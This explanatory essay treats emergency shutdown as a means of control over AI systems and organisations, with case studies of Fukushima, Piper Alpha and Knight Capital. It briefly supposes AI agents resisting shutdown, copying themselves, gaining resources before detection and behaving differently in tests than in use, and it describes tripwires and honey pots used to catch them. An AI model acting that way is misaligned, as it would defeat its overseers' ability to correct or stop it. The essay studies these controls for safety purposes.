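# Emergency shutdown as a means of control over AI systems and complex organisations

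## What emergency shutdown is and what it needs in order to work

Emergency shutdown means stopping a whole system, or all access to it, at once to prevent harm. Factory machines have a red button for this. Nuclear reactors have control rods that slide into the core when sensors detect an earthquake, stock exchanges can halt trading, and a company that runs an artificial intelligence (AI) model on its own computers can stop answering requests to it. A kill switch is the mechanism someone uses to order and carry out such a stop, whether it is a circuit or a clause in a law.

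Emergency shutdown is attractive partly because an overseer may be able to turn off a misbehaving system without being able to explain or repair the fault. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how AI could cause a catastrophe, accepts that shutdown is a practical and effective safeguard for a model on known infrastructure, because its operators can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or switch off the hardware. If the dangerous activity extends to other systems and organisations, or people have already acted on the model's output, switching off the original model may still help, but it may not stop the wider process and does not reverse the consequences.

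### The ladder of control capabilities

Shutdown is the most drastic of several things an overseer can do. A control capability is anything that lets an overseer change or limit what a system does, and the main ones form a rough ladder of severity:

1. Monitoring: watching what the system does. This changes nothing by itself, but every other step depends on it.
2. Restriction: narrowing what the system may do while it goes on running, for instance by capping the number of requests it answers, or by taking a tool away from an AI agent (a model set to carry out a task by taking actions with tools, over many steps).
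3. Isolation: cutting one part of the system off from the rest while the rest keeps running.
4. Rollback: replacing the running version with an earlier one.
5. Shutdown: stopping everything, or all access to it.

Most of what an AI company can do in an emergency lies in the middle of this ladder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists five responses to a security incident, none of which turns off the whole service: isolating the servers that answer queries, revoking customers' access, freezing the pipelines customers use to adapt a model to their own data, restricting what agents can do, and rolling back to a known-safe checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model).

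*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which controls are feasible on models already in use, describes a platform with four documented procedures. The operator first limits the rate of access, then suspends a particular customer, then retires a particular model version with notice to its users, and under specified catastrophic conditions terminates the platform itself. Four vendors offer parts of this. For its Bedrock platform, though, Amazon documents its standard procedure for discontinuing a service, in which it notifies customers and helps them migrate. Google has a similar procedure and adds terms for consent and revocation for certain designated models. Procedures built around notice and migration are much better suited to retiring an old product than to stopping a system within the hour.

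Developers' own safety policies also mention the more drastic measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of the chip maker NVIDIA, under which the company may roll back or discontinue a model if significant risks of misuse emerge after release. The policy also provides for regular drills for fast-moving emergencies, but this is a statement of intent, and the drills are useful only if they are carried out.

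The order of the rungs is not strict. A rollback disturbs users very little if the earlier version is nearly as good, but it achieves nothing if the earlier version has the same fault, and it cannot recall an email that the later version sent. Still, the ladder is the basis of what crisis planners call a graduated response, a set of measures ordered by severity that ends with full shutdown. A company can adopt one for itself, or a law can prescribe it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes managing loss-of-control incidents as a new research area whose most relevant work is about a year old. The paper borrows its stages from the ordinary handling of computer security incidents: preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and review.

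### Tripwires

Automatic shutdown appeared early in the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, where it was called a "tripwire". The term comes from chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more capable than humans. According to *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom separates methods that limit what an AI can do from methods that shape what it wants. He puts tripwires in the first group, along with "boxing" (minimising the AI's contact with the outside world), incentives that make cooperation the AI's best option, and "stunting" (limiting its faculties or its information).

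A tripwire is a test that developers run without the AI's knowledge, linked to a mechanism that shuts the AI down if it crosses a set boundary. The test can concern behaviour (such as an attempt to open a forbidden network connection), ability (such as a sudden jump in skill) or the content of the system's processing. Developers can combine it with a "honey pot", an opportunity to misbehave that is set as bait. A tripwire connects the bottom rung of the ladder directly to the top one, with no human decision in between. This makes shutdown faster, but nobody considers whether the particular alarm warrants it.

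The summary also gives two opposing reactions. Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book, thought it gave too little attention to basic ways of pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. His point applies much better to a machine in a known building than to software that someone can copy. The other reaction is that boxing, stunting and tripwires merely stall a dangerous system, because the developers who stopped it still do not know how to use it safely and a less careful group may meanwhile build one without constraints. The summary's author acknowledges that this may be too pessimistic, since a constrained AI might still be useful enough to help make the situation more stable.

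### How machines stop

Engineers of ordinary machinery settled many of the practical details long ago. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, defines the function as one that a single human action starts in order to avert or reduce a hazard. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not by itself restart the machine.

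IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop, which the robot-arm maker Universal Robots explains in *Stop Categories*. In a category 0 stop, the robot loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to rest in an orderly way and then loses power. In category 2, it comes to rest and keeps its power. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the emergency-stop standard, only categories 0 and 1 qualify as emergency stops, and the choice between them depends on an assessment of the particular machine's risks. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*, an article for machine builders, treats category 1 as the usual choice.

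Some parts of a dangerous machine may need power during an emergency stop because they prevent accidents. Both editions of the ISO standard mention magnetic chucks and brakes as equipment that may have to keep working through a stop. A magnetic chuck holds a piece of metal in place while a tool cuts it. If an electromagnetic chuck loses its current while the piece is spinning, the piece flies off.

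An operator can stop an AI agent immediately or let it finish or undo its current step first. If the operator stops it immediately while it is moving a company's records from one database to another, the records may end up in neither. A controlled stop avoids this but gives the agent more time to act, which is reasonable if the agent is merely prone to mistakes but unwise if its actions are themselves the danger.

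Under the ISO standard, an emergency stop is a complementary measure, and a manufacturer may not use it as a substitute for guards and other safeguards. The standard also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

### Six conditions

A shutdown can fail even when the button works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* identifies three assumptions behind the belief that an off switch is enough: that people can identify the danger in time, reach the components it sits in, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansion. Together with the machine standards, these two lists yield six conditions for a working shutdown.

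- Detection. Someone has to notice the danger, and recognise it as a danger, while a stop can still help. For AI this is in poor shape. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research institute RAND, looked at loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside its operators' direction and they cannot readily correct it. They found no consensus on which capabilities could lead there or on what the best warning signs are. Detection now rests largely on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test from how it behaves in use.

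- Authority. Somebody must have the right to order the stop, and must know that they have it. *Can't we just unplug it?* raises the question of who "we" are when people say that we could unplug a system, and admits that much more needs saying about it. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. An official who wants to act early therefore has little to point to.

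- Speed. The stop has to take effect before the damage does, and the clock covers noticing, deciding and carrying out. Access to the switch is no help if events outrun all three. Faster shutdown mechanisms for data centres shorten only the last step, and the essay rates them as "a minor palliative".

- Reach. This is how much of the harmful activity the stop command actually ends. ISO has a term for the same thing, the "span of control" of an emergency stop device, meaning the predetermined section of machinery that the device governs. On a factory floor a designer can draw that section on a plan. Large software services are harder, because their engineers deliberately remove every single point of failure so that the service survives a power cut to some of its machines. A system that copies itself is harder still. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI gains control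 of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

- A safe state. Once stopped, the system must do no further harm without anyone acting. ISO's version is that the machine has to stop without additional hazards and "without any further intervention".

- A fallback. Something else has to supply the service while the system is off. Otherwise the shutdown causes collateral damage, which is harm to people and systems that were not the danger. Dependence has a political side too, as the essay points out: whoever would lose a livelihood or a comfort has a reason to oppose the stop.

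All six conditions can be met to different degrees, and a weakness in one tends to weaken others. Late detection leaves more copies to find, for example, and anyone with the authority to order a shutdown will be slower to do so if there is no fallback. Defence is the only one of the essay's six properties without its own condition, because an AI agent that resists being stopped can undermine detection, speed and reach at once.

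### Why a stopped system may still be dangerous

A nuclear reactor is the clearest example of why the safe state needs separate attention. The reactor makes heat by fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei in a chain reaction. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds by absorbing neutrons, but they don't affect the fragments of the split nuclei, which are unstable and keep giving off heat as they decay.

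Yoshida (2011), in *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat*, puts decay heat at about 6.5 per cent of a reactor's operating power immediately after shutdown, falling to a tenth of that in eight hours and a hundredth in about four months. These figures cover only the products of fission and leave out heavier elements such as plutonium, which add some heat. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives rounder and somewhat higher figures of roughly 7 per cent at shutdown, 2 per cent within the first hour and 1 per cent within the first day. On the rounder figures, a reactor that was running at 1,000 megawatts still produces 70 megawatts at the moment it stops and about 20 an hour later, and the fuel melts if nothing carries this heat away.

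Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, on the coast of Japan, were running at full power when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Sensors detected the ground motion and units 1, 2 and 3 shut down automatically, as designed, according to the accident report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, confirms in its *1.1 Accident Review* that all the control rods went in.

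The earthquake had also cut the power lines to the site, and the cooling systems needed electricity for operation or control. Emergency diesel generators started, again as designed. Unit 1 had a passive condenser with enough water for eight hours of cooling, and the operators were switching it on and off to keep the reactor vessel from cooling too fast. Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by steam from their own reactors and designed to run for at least four hours. The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the seawall stopped it. The second arrived about ten minutes later and ran up to a height of 14 to 15 metres, but the wall was designed for only 5.5 metres. It flooded the generators and the seawater pumps. Batteries flooded or ran down, and operators in the control rooms lost the means to monitor and cool the reactors.

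The fuel in all three reactors melted, and all three containment vessels were breached. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in the buildings of units 1, 3 and 4. Unit 4 had not been running, and TEPCO believes the gas reached it from unit 3 through the pipes connecting both units to a shared exhaust stack. The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres.

Shutting the reactors down was still right, since a reactor at full power would have been far worse. Every operating reactor at the four other nuclear plants on that coast came through its shutdown safely, and the difference was in the cooling. The stop command cuts a reactor's heat output by more than nine-tenths within seconds, but a second system has to remove the remaining heat for months, and the same disaster can disable that system.

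Software has one advantage, which is that a stopped program computes nothing more. But whatever it started beforehand can continue, such as orders already sent to a market, jobs scheduled on other machines, and instructions that people are still following. Whether a halted AI system is in a safe state depends on these.

### When stopping is worth its cost

Even a shutdown that meets all six conditions has a cost, and the alarm may be false. A simple rule takes both into account. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, D the damage if it is true and the system keeps running, r the share of that damage that stopping would prevent, and C the cost of stopping, which the overseer bears whether or not the alarm is true.

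If the overseer leaves the system running, the expected loss is p × D. If the overseer stops it, the expected loss is the cost of stopping plus the damage that the stop fails to prevent, or C + p × (1 − r) × D. Stopping is the better choice when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

p × r × D > C

or, as a threshold for the alarm, p > C / (r × D).

All of these conditions except authority affect a symbol in the rule. Good detection raises p when an alarm sounds. Reach, speed and a safe state raise r, and a fallback lowers C. Authority is left out because the rule is meant for somebody who is already entitled to apply it.

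In an invented example, a company monitors an AI service, and the chance that something is seriously wrong in any given period is 1 in 1,000. Its detector catches 90 per cent of real problems and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless periods. In 100,000 periods there are 100 real problems, of which the detector catches 90, and 99,900 harmless periods, which produce 999 false alarms. So 90 of the 1,089 alarms are true, and p is about 8.3 per cent. Although the detector sounds excellent, about eleven in twelve of its alarms are false because serious problems are rare.

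Suppose the damage D would be $500 million. A full shutdown would prevent 60 per cent of it and cost $30 million. Isolating the affected part would prevent 40 per cent and cost $3 million.

| Measure | r | C | Threshold for p | Expected damage prevented at p = 8.3% | Net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.6 | $30m | 10% | $24.8m | −$5.2m |
| Isolation | 0.4 | $3m | 1.5% | $16.5m | +$13.5m |

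The company should isolate and should not shut down. If the false-alarm rate were 0.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent, p would exceed 10 per cent and shutdown would be better than doing nothing, but still not better than isolation. Shutdown prevents another fifth of the damage but costs $27 million more than isolation, which is worth paying only when p exceeds 27 per cent.

If a second detector with the same error rates also fires, and its errors are independent of the first one's, p rises to about 89 per cent and full shutdown becomes clearly the best choice. This supports a graduated response, in which the overseer takes a less disruptive measure at the first alarm, keeps it in place while looking for confirmation, and shuts the system down fully only when confirmation comes. The plan fails if the damage happens before the second alarm, or if both detectors share a flaw that causes them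 to make the same mistake.

Machine designers try to spare the operator this calculation. ISO's 2015 standard requires an emergency stop to be designed so that nobody has to consider its effects before deciding to press it. The designer has weighed the consequences in advance and made C so small that a wrong press loses only a little work. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller does not need to estimate p. No designer has yet managed this for a service on which thousands of businesses depend, so the person at the switch has to think about the consequences during the emergency.

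### What the rule leaves out

D is not known for the most serious dangers, though the example treats it as if it were. Suppose the estimate of $500 million is right 99 times in 100, but in the other case the damage would be $100 billion. The average rises to about $1.5 billion, the threshold for shutdown falls from 10 per cent to a little over 3, and the first alarm is enough to make shutdown better than doing nothing. Two-thirds of that average comes from the unlikely case, about which the company knows least. Two careful people who disagree only about that case can reach opposite decisions about the same alarm.

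If D has no upper bound, as some people hold about the loss of humanity's future, the rule is no longer useful, because it requires a shutdown for any probability above zero and any finite C. An overseer who followed it would shut the system down on every alarm, including the eleven out of twelve that are false, and would have no working system. Someone who did not accept that D is unbounded would learn nothing from the calculation. A shutdown can also endanger lives, for instance in a hospital, and then C is as hard to quantify as D.

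The rule also adds up costs and damage regardless of who bears them. In the example, if only $100 million of the $500 million in damage would fall on the company and the rest on others, the company's own threshold for shutdown is 50 per cent instead of 10, so it will keep running through alarms at which society would want it to stop. A company can also shut down too readily. If a shutdown would cost its customers $120 million on top of its own $30 million, the threshold that counts everybody's losses is 50 per cent, but a company that counts only its own losses will stop at 10.

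## Piper Alpha, 1988: the neighbouring platforms that kept pumping

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. It burned and collapsed on the night of 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. The control room operator pressed the emergency stop immediately after the first explosion. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil for another 40 minutes to an hour into a pipeline they shared with Piper Alpha. Their crews were in no immediate danger, and their owners would bear the cost of stopping. Some of that oil probably fed the fire.

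The British government appointed a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry. It sat for 180 days, and most later accounts of the disaster draw on his report of November 1990.

### The pipeline network

The oil company Occidental operated Piper Alpha, the hub of a pipeline network that linked it to three other platforms. Occidental also ran Claymore, Texaco ran Tartan, and Total ran MCP-01, a compression platform that passed gas on to the Scottish mainland. Sylvester-Evans, a manager at the engineering firm that investigated the disaster for the Crown, describes the pipelines in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (1990).

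| Pipeline | Length | Contents | Direction of flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main oil line to the Flotta terminal in Orkney | 127 miles | about 70,000 tonnes of oil | Piper Alpha to shore |
| Tartan gas line | 11.5 miles | 450 tonnes of gas | Tartan to Piper Alpha |
| MCP-01 gas line | 33.5 miles | 1,280 tonnes of gas | Piper Alpha to MCP-01 |
| Claymore gas line | 21.5 miles | 260 tonnes of gas | either way |

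Oil from Tartan went first to Claymore. Oil from both platforms then joined Piper Alpha's main line at a junction about 20 miles to the west and flowed on to Flotta, so in normal operation none of it came near Piper Alpha.

The platform's process equipment held about 80 tonnes of oil and gas, while the three gas pipelines held nearly 2,000 tonnes. *Process Safety Thirty Years After Piper Alpha Disaster*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the pipelines.

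### What the emergency stop did

*Piper Alpha*, by the chemical engineers Macleod and Richardson, retells Cullen's most likely explanation for the first explosion. At about 21:45 a pump tripped, and the operators started bringing the spare one back into use. They did not know that a maintenance crew had removed the spare's pressure relief valve and covered the opening with a metal disc that was not fully tightened. As little as 30 kilograms of condensate, a liquid that is mostly propane, leaked out and exploded. The surrounding walls could resist a fire but not a blast. The explosion wrecked the control room, cut off power and communications, and broke pipes in the module where the crew separated oil from gas.

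The emergency stop did much of what its designers intended. It stopped production from Piper Alpha's own wells, and all but two of the safety valves deep in the wells closed. Within minutes the process equipment had released its gas through the flare, a burner at the end of a boom. The gas pipelines to Tartan and Claymore had separate stop buttons, which nobody pressed, but their valves probably closed by themselves when the power failed.

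However, these valves were on the platform, at the top of the risers, the pipes that climb from the seabed to the deck. A closed valve kept gas out of the equipment beyond it, but the riser below was still full of gas, at more than 120 times atmospheric pressure in two of the three lines. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Cullen's report, nothing protected this part of the risers from fire. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) states that the gas risers had no shut-off valves. Sylvester-Evans says there was one on every pipeline, and his account is more reliable because his firm did much of the technical work for the inquiry.

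The valve on the main oil line appears not to have closed tightly. Because that line had broken on Piper Alpha, oil from Tartan and Claymore could flow back to the burning platform more easily than on to Orkney. It flooded the floor of the oil module and spilled down to a deck that divers used. The oil would normally have dripped through the deck's steel grating into the sea, but the divers had covered the grating with rubber mats. The oil collected there and burned directly beneath the gas risers.

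At 22:20 the Tartan riser burst and released gas at about 3 tonnes a second. The other two gas risers burst over the following hour.

| Time | On Piper Alpha | On Tartan and Claymore |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | First explosion; the operator presses the emergency stop | Both continue production |
| 22:04 to 22:08 | The radio operator sends distress calls, then abandons the radio room | |
| Shortly before 22:20 | | Both managers know of an explosion and a fire |
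| 22:20 | The Tartan gas riser bursts | |
| About 22:30 | | Tartan shuts its gas line to Piper Alpha |
| About 22:40 | | Tartan starts to shut down oil production |
| 22:50 | The MCP-01 gas riser bursts | |
| 22:55 to 23:00 | | Claymore stops its oil |
| 23:20 | The Claymore gas riser bursts | Both are still releasing, or only starting to release, the gas in their lines |
| About 23:45 | The platform begins to collapse | |

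Macleod and Richardson say Claymore's oil shutdown began at about 23:00, and Lloyd's Market Association says the flow ended 55 minutes after the first explosion. The two times differ by only a few minutes. Macleod and Richardson give no time for MCP-01, but they say the delay was worst on Claymore and Tartan.

### Why the managers waited

The managers of Tartan and Claymore had the physical means to stop production on their own platforms. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* notes that the fire was visible from both. But after the explosion, the people who could have explained the situation could not communicate. The Center for Chemical Process Safety says the managers knew that Piper Alpha had a problem but not how severe it was, and assumed that someone would instruct them to stop if necessary.

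The crews on the neighbouring platforms were waiting to hear from Occidental's and Texaco's offices on shore. Human Factors 101 reports that they did not feel empowered to stop without an instruction from those offices. Claymore's manager eventually received an order from Aberdeen, but the people there had even less information than the crews, because they could not see the fire and had also lost contact with Piper Alpha.

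The Center for Chemical Process Safety says that the managers had not been trained to respond to an emergency on another platform, and that different companies owned or operated the platforms. On Piper Alpha itself, nobody had held a full-scale shutdown drill in three years.

Many of the men on Piper Alpha were also waiting for instructions. They gathered in the accommodation block, as their training required, and expected helicopters, but smoke had covered the landing deck within about a minute of the first explosion. No one ordered them to leave, and 81 of them died there. The 61 survivors found their own way to the sea, some by climbing down knotted ropes and others by jumping from as high as 50 metres. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that Cullen had concluded that an instruction to get out by any available means might have saved many lives (Hansard, 1990).

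The cost of stopping may also have influenced the managers. A platform that stops for a night can still extract the oil later. Even at Piper Alpha, which was exporting just under 125,000 barrels a day, an hour's stop would have deferred only about 5,200 barrels. But restarting takes work and has its own dangers. For example, a platform that loses all power while drilling can end up with its drill stuck deep in the well.

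Occidental had already been reluctant to stop production that summer. Rae, a former worker on Piper Alpha, told a US National Academies workshop that the platform typically shut down for three to six weeks in summer while crews tested its safety valves. In 1988, he said, the company would not consider this because demand for oil and the cash it brought in were too high. Maintenance therefore went on while the plant was running. His account concerns a planned shutdown. At most, it suggests how Claymore's manager, who also worked for Occidental, might have expected the company to view an unnecessary one. It has no bearing on Tartan's manager, who worked for Texaco.

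Even so, the expected benefit of stopping outweighed the lost production. If a manager had believed that stopping his oil gave only a 2 per cent chance of saving the 165 people who would otherwise die on Piper Alpha, stopping would still have saved more than three lives in expectation. It would have deferred production by a few hours. But those people were on another platform, and he would have to answer for the lost production himself.

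### What an earlier stop would have changed

Macleod and Richardson conclude that the neighbouring platforms almost certainly could not have saved Piper Alpha from the gas. Stopping the flow into a gas pipeline leaves the gas already inside it under pressure, and the other platforms could not have burned off enough of it in time. A report that Occidental commissioned in 1986 had warned that depressurising the pipelines would take hours, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety puts it at several days. Both are far longer than the 20 minutes it took for the first riser to burst.

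The oil was different, because Tartan and Claymore were still adding to it. Macleod and Richardson think that shutting the oil lines between the platforms would probably have helped, because with the pumps off, less oil would have run backwards into the fire beneath the risers, and the Tartan riser might have lasted longer.

This conclusion depends on a valve having failed to close tightly, but nobody has examined the valve. The platform's equipment sank, and the inquiry decided that recovering it was impractical, so investigators had to infer the leak from the behaviour of the fire and survivors' testimony. Sylvester-Evans, writing before Cullen published his report, described the leak only as possible.

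Both managers also had little time to act. They learned of the fire shortly before 22:20, when the first riser burst, and Macleod and Richardson consider the platform doomed from that point. To protect that riser, the neighbouring platforms would have had to stop the oil in the first few minutes, when their only signs of trouble were a lost connection and perhaps a distress call. The lack of communication in the first 20 minutes probably mattered more than the long and more striking delays after 22:20.

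A few extra minutes could still have saved lives. About thirty of the survivors escaped from the north-west corner of the platform, where fast rescue boats picked people up until the fireball at 22:20 forced those still there to jump.

Piper Alpha's own fire pumps might also have slowed the disaster. Like a stopped reactor, the platform needed cooling after its shutdown, and Macleod and Richardson think water on the structure and pipelines might have prevented or at least significantly delayed the rupture of the gas lines. But the crew routinely kept the pumps on manual control so that divers wouldn't be sucked into the intakes, and smoke and fire stopped anyone from reaching the pumps to start them. Even with the pumps running, the water might not have helped much, because about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-affected module had been blocked when tested two months earlier.

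### Valves, authority and the safety case

New valves were the quickest remedy. Wakeham told Parliament in November 1990 that the government had already introduced regulations on emergency shutdown valves, following his department's own technical investigation. The 1989 regulations covered the position of valves on risers and the need for further valves on the seabed. Cullen recalled in 2018, in The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha*, that Occidental's management had rejected seabed valves as impractical and relied on valves that the first explosion wrecked.

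The Tartan pipeline held about 39 tonnes of gas per mile, so a tight seabed valve a quarter of a mile from Piper Alpha would have left about 10 tonnes on the platform's side to feed the fire, instead of 450. Ten tonnes of burning gas can still kill people, but at the initial rate of release it would last for seconds or minutes rather than hours. Such a valve allows an emergency stop to hold back gas that is already in the pipeline, which no decision on Tartan could have done that night.

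Valves do not help a manager who is unsure whether he may stop production. The company can fix this by telling him in advance that he may do so on his own judgement and will not be penalised if the alarm turns out to be false. A shutdown still costs the company as much, but the manager risks less by ordering one, so he can act on weaker evidence. He also needs practice, because a power he has never used, even in a drill, is easy to forget in a crisis.

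Cullen's main recommendation was a new system of regulation. Before 1988, regulators mainly prescribed particular equipment and practices and sent inspectors to check them. In the debate on Wakeham's statement, the opposition's Frank Dobson said that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations. Under the new system, each operator must submit a safety case, a document showing that it has identified and controls its major hazards and can shelter and evacuate its people. A new installation cannot start work until the regulator accepts its safety case. The operator must audit whether its staff follow its procedures, and the regulator reviews those audits.

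The government accepted this proposal and moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Critics had seen the department's two roles as a conflict of interest, but Wakeham told Parliament that Cullen had found no evidence that the department had put production before safety.

The safety case addresses a failure that came before the emergency. The Center for Chemical Process Safety reports that about a year before the disaster, an engineering report warned Occidental's management that a large gas fire could endanger the evacuation of the platform. Management thought such a fire unlikely and pointed to the existing protective systems. An operator that has to write a safety case must explain how its protective systems would survive the fire they are meant to control. For a platform like Piper Alpha,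 it must also cover the pipelines that other companies help to fill, which held 2,000 tonnes of oil and gas in addition to the 80 tonnes on the platform itself.

The industry's trade association credits the new regime with a marked fall in injuries since 1997. However, injury rates mostly reflect common accidents, so they are weak evidence of the risk of a disaster that may happen once in decades.

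### Silence as a stop signal

When Piper Alpha lost power after the explosion, the valves on its gas lines probably closed, because their designers had made closing the default. But the managers of the neighbouring platforms kept producing after they lost contact with Piper Alpha, because their default was to continue.

Operators could reverse this by having each platform treat lost contact as an order to stop. Nobody would have to telephone Aberdeen, but every broken radio link would halt production. Suppose four connected platforms each have three false alarms a year. If each alarm stops only its own platform, the network has 12 unnecessary stops a year. If every alarm stops all four, it has 48. At half a day per stop, each platform loses six days of production a year instead of one and a half. The number of unnecessary stops grows with the square of the number of platforms, so operators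 of a large network would have a strong reason to disable the link.

A narrower rule would interrupt less production. A platform that lost contact with a neighbour could close only the lines through which its oil or gas could reach that neighbour, and keep producing whatever it could send elsewhere. On Piper Alpha's network, this would still have meant stopping the oil from Tartan and Claymore, because both used the line to Flotta and had no other route. Their owners could have paid for a second route or a valve at the junction, or accepted an occasional unnecessary shutdown.

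Claymore stopped production for safety reasons years later, under a new owner, Talisman. According to Energy Voice, HSE halted production that August by serving the company with a prohibition notice after five serious leaks in eight weeks. Because that decision, too, came from outside the platform, and the regulator had weeks to make it, it is weak evidence of what an installation manager would now do in the first ten minutes of a fire on a neighbouring platform.

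## Knight Capital and stock market trading halts: stopping automated trading

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock exchanges for about 45 minutes. Knight's staff left the system connected to the market while they looked for the fault, even though the firm controlled the system and bore the loss. The managers of the platforms near Piper Alpha, by contrast, would have had to stop their own production to protect people on another platform.

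An automatic limit could have stopped Knight's automated trading within seconds. Stock exchanges have used such limits since 1988 to halt trading when prices fall sharply, but China's experience in January 2016 suggests that a badly set limit can speed up the fall.

### One server out of eight

The main public record of that morning is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

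Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took in large orders and split each one into smaller orders, which it sent to exchanges until it had bought or sold the whole quantity. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The fault had built up over nine years:

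1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 programmers moved the part of the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded and told it when to stop. Nobody tested Power Peg again. From then on, it would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything activated it.
3. In 2012 programmers reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, to activate the new code. The same flag had once activated Power Peg, which they meant to delete.
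4. From 27 July technicians installed the new code in stages. One of them missed the last of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule that a second person should check.

From 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

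Seven servers handled the new programme's orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the 212 orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

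In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10 per cent. At the time, the exchanges automatically paused trading in individual stocks after sharp price moves. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* (Cui and Gozluklu, 2016) examines rules under which a stock that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes stopped trading for five minutes. However, a stock that Knight pushed up by 10 per cent over half an hour might never trigger this rule, and a pause in one stock did not stop SMARS from trading the other 153.

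### Why Knight stayed connected

Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. The surplus shares were collecting in an internal account, the 33 Account, on which Knight had set a limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions had grown at a constant rate, they would have passed that limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders.

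Staff had to spot the breach on a monitoring screen that gave no alarms, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

Knight did have automatic stops elsewhere. According to a footnote by the SEC, certain strategies of one trading group shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit and loss limits. Apparently the firm had put the stop where it expected losses, and not on SMARS, a router meant only to pass on orders. Most of Knight's checks for mistaken orders came before SMARS, so they could not catch orders that SMARS itself created.

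Knight lacked a procedure for disconnecting for a similar reason. In 2011 a new SEC rule began requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, one of Knight's trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

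On 1 August the problem went to the technology team, who tried to find and repair the fault while the system kept trading. They could have disconnected SMARS without finding the fault, knowing only that something was badly wrong. Disconnecting it would also have interrupted genuine orders, but customers could have sent those to other brokers. The SEC concluded that the team had needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market".

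### The repair that spread the fault

One of the team's attempted repairs made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers on which it was working correctly:

1. Before the change, the seven updated servers used the flag to run the new code, and only the eighth used it to run Power Peg.
2. Removing the new code returned the seven servers to their earlier version, which still contained Power Peg.
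3. Orders for the new programme kept arriving with the flag set.
4. The seven servers now responded to the flag by running Power Peg, as the eighth already did.

After this change, all of the flagged orders reached Power Peg, up from one in eight if Knight had been spreading its orders evenly across the servers.

Companies ordinarily remove a new release if something goes wrong on its first day, because the earlier version worked the day before. But Knight's earlier version had been safe only while no order carried the flag, so a proper rollback would also have had to remove the flag from incoming orders.

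Taking the eighth server offline would have ended the faulty trading with very little disruption, but the team would first have had to identify it as the source. Disconnecting all eight servers would have worked whatever the cause. The milder measures on the ladder of control capabilities cause less disruption partly because they are more selective, but an operator who does not yet understand the fault may apply them to the wrong part of the system.

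### What an earlier stop would have saved

Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had built up at a constant rate, each minute by which trading was stopped sooner would have reduced it by about $10.2 million.

| SMARS disconnected after | Loss | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10m | $450m |
| 5 minutes | $51m | $409m |
| 10 minutes | $102m | $358m |
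| 20 minutes | $204m | $256m |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $460m | nothing |

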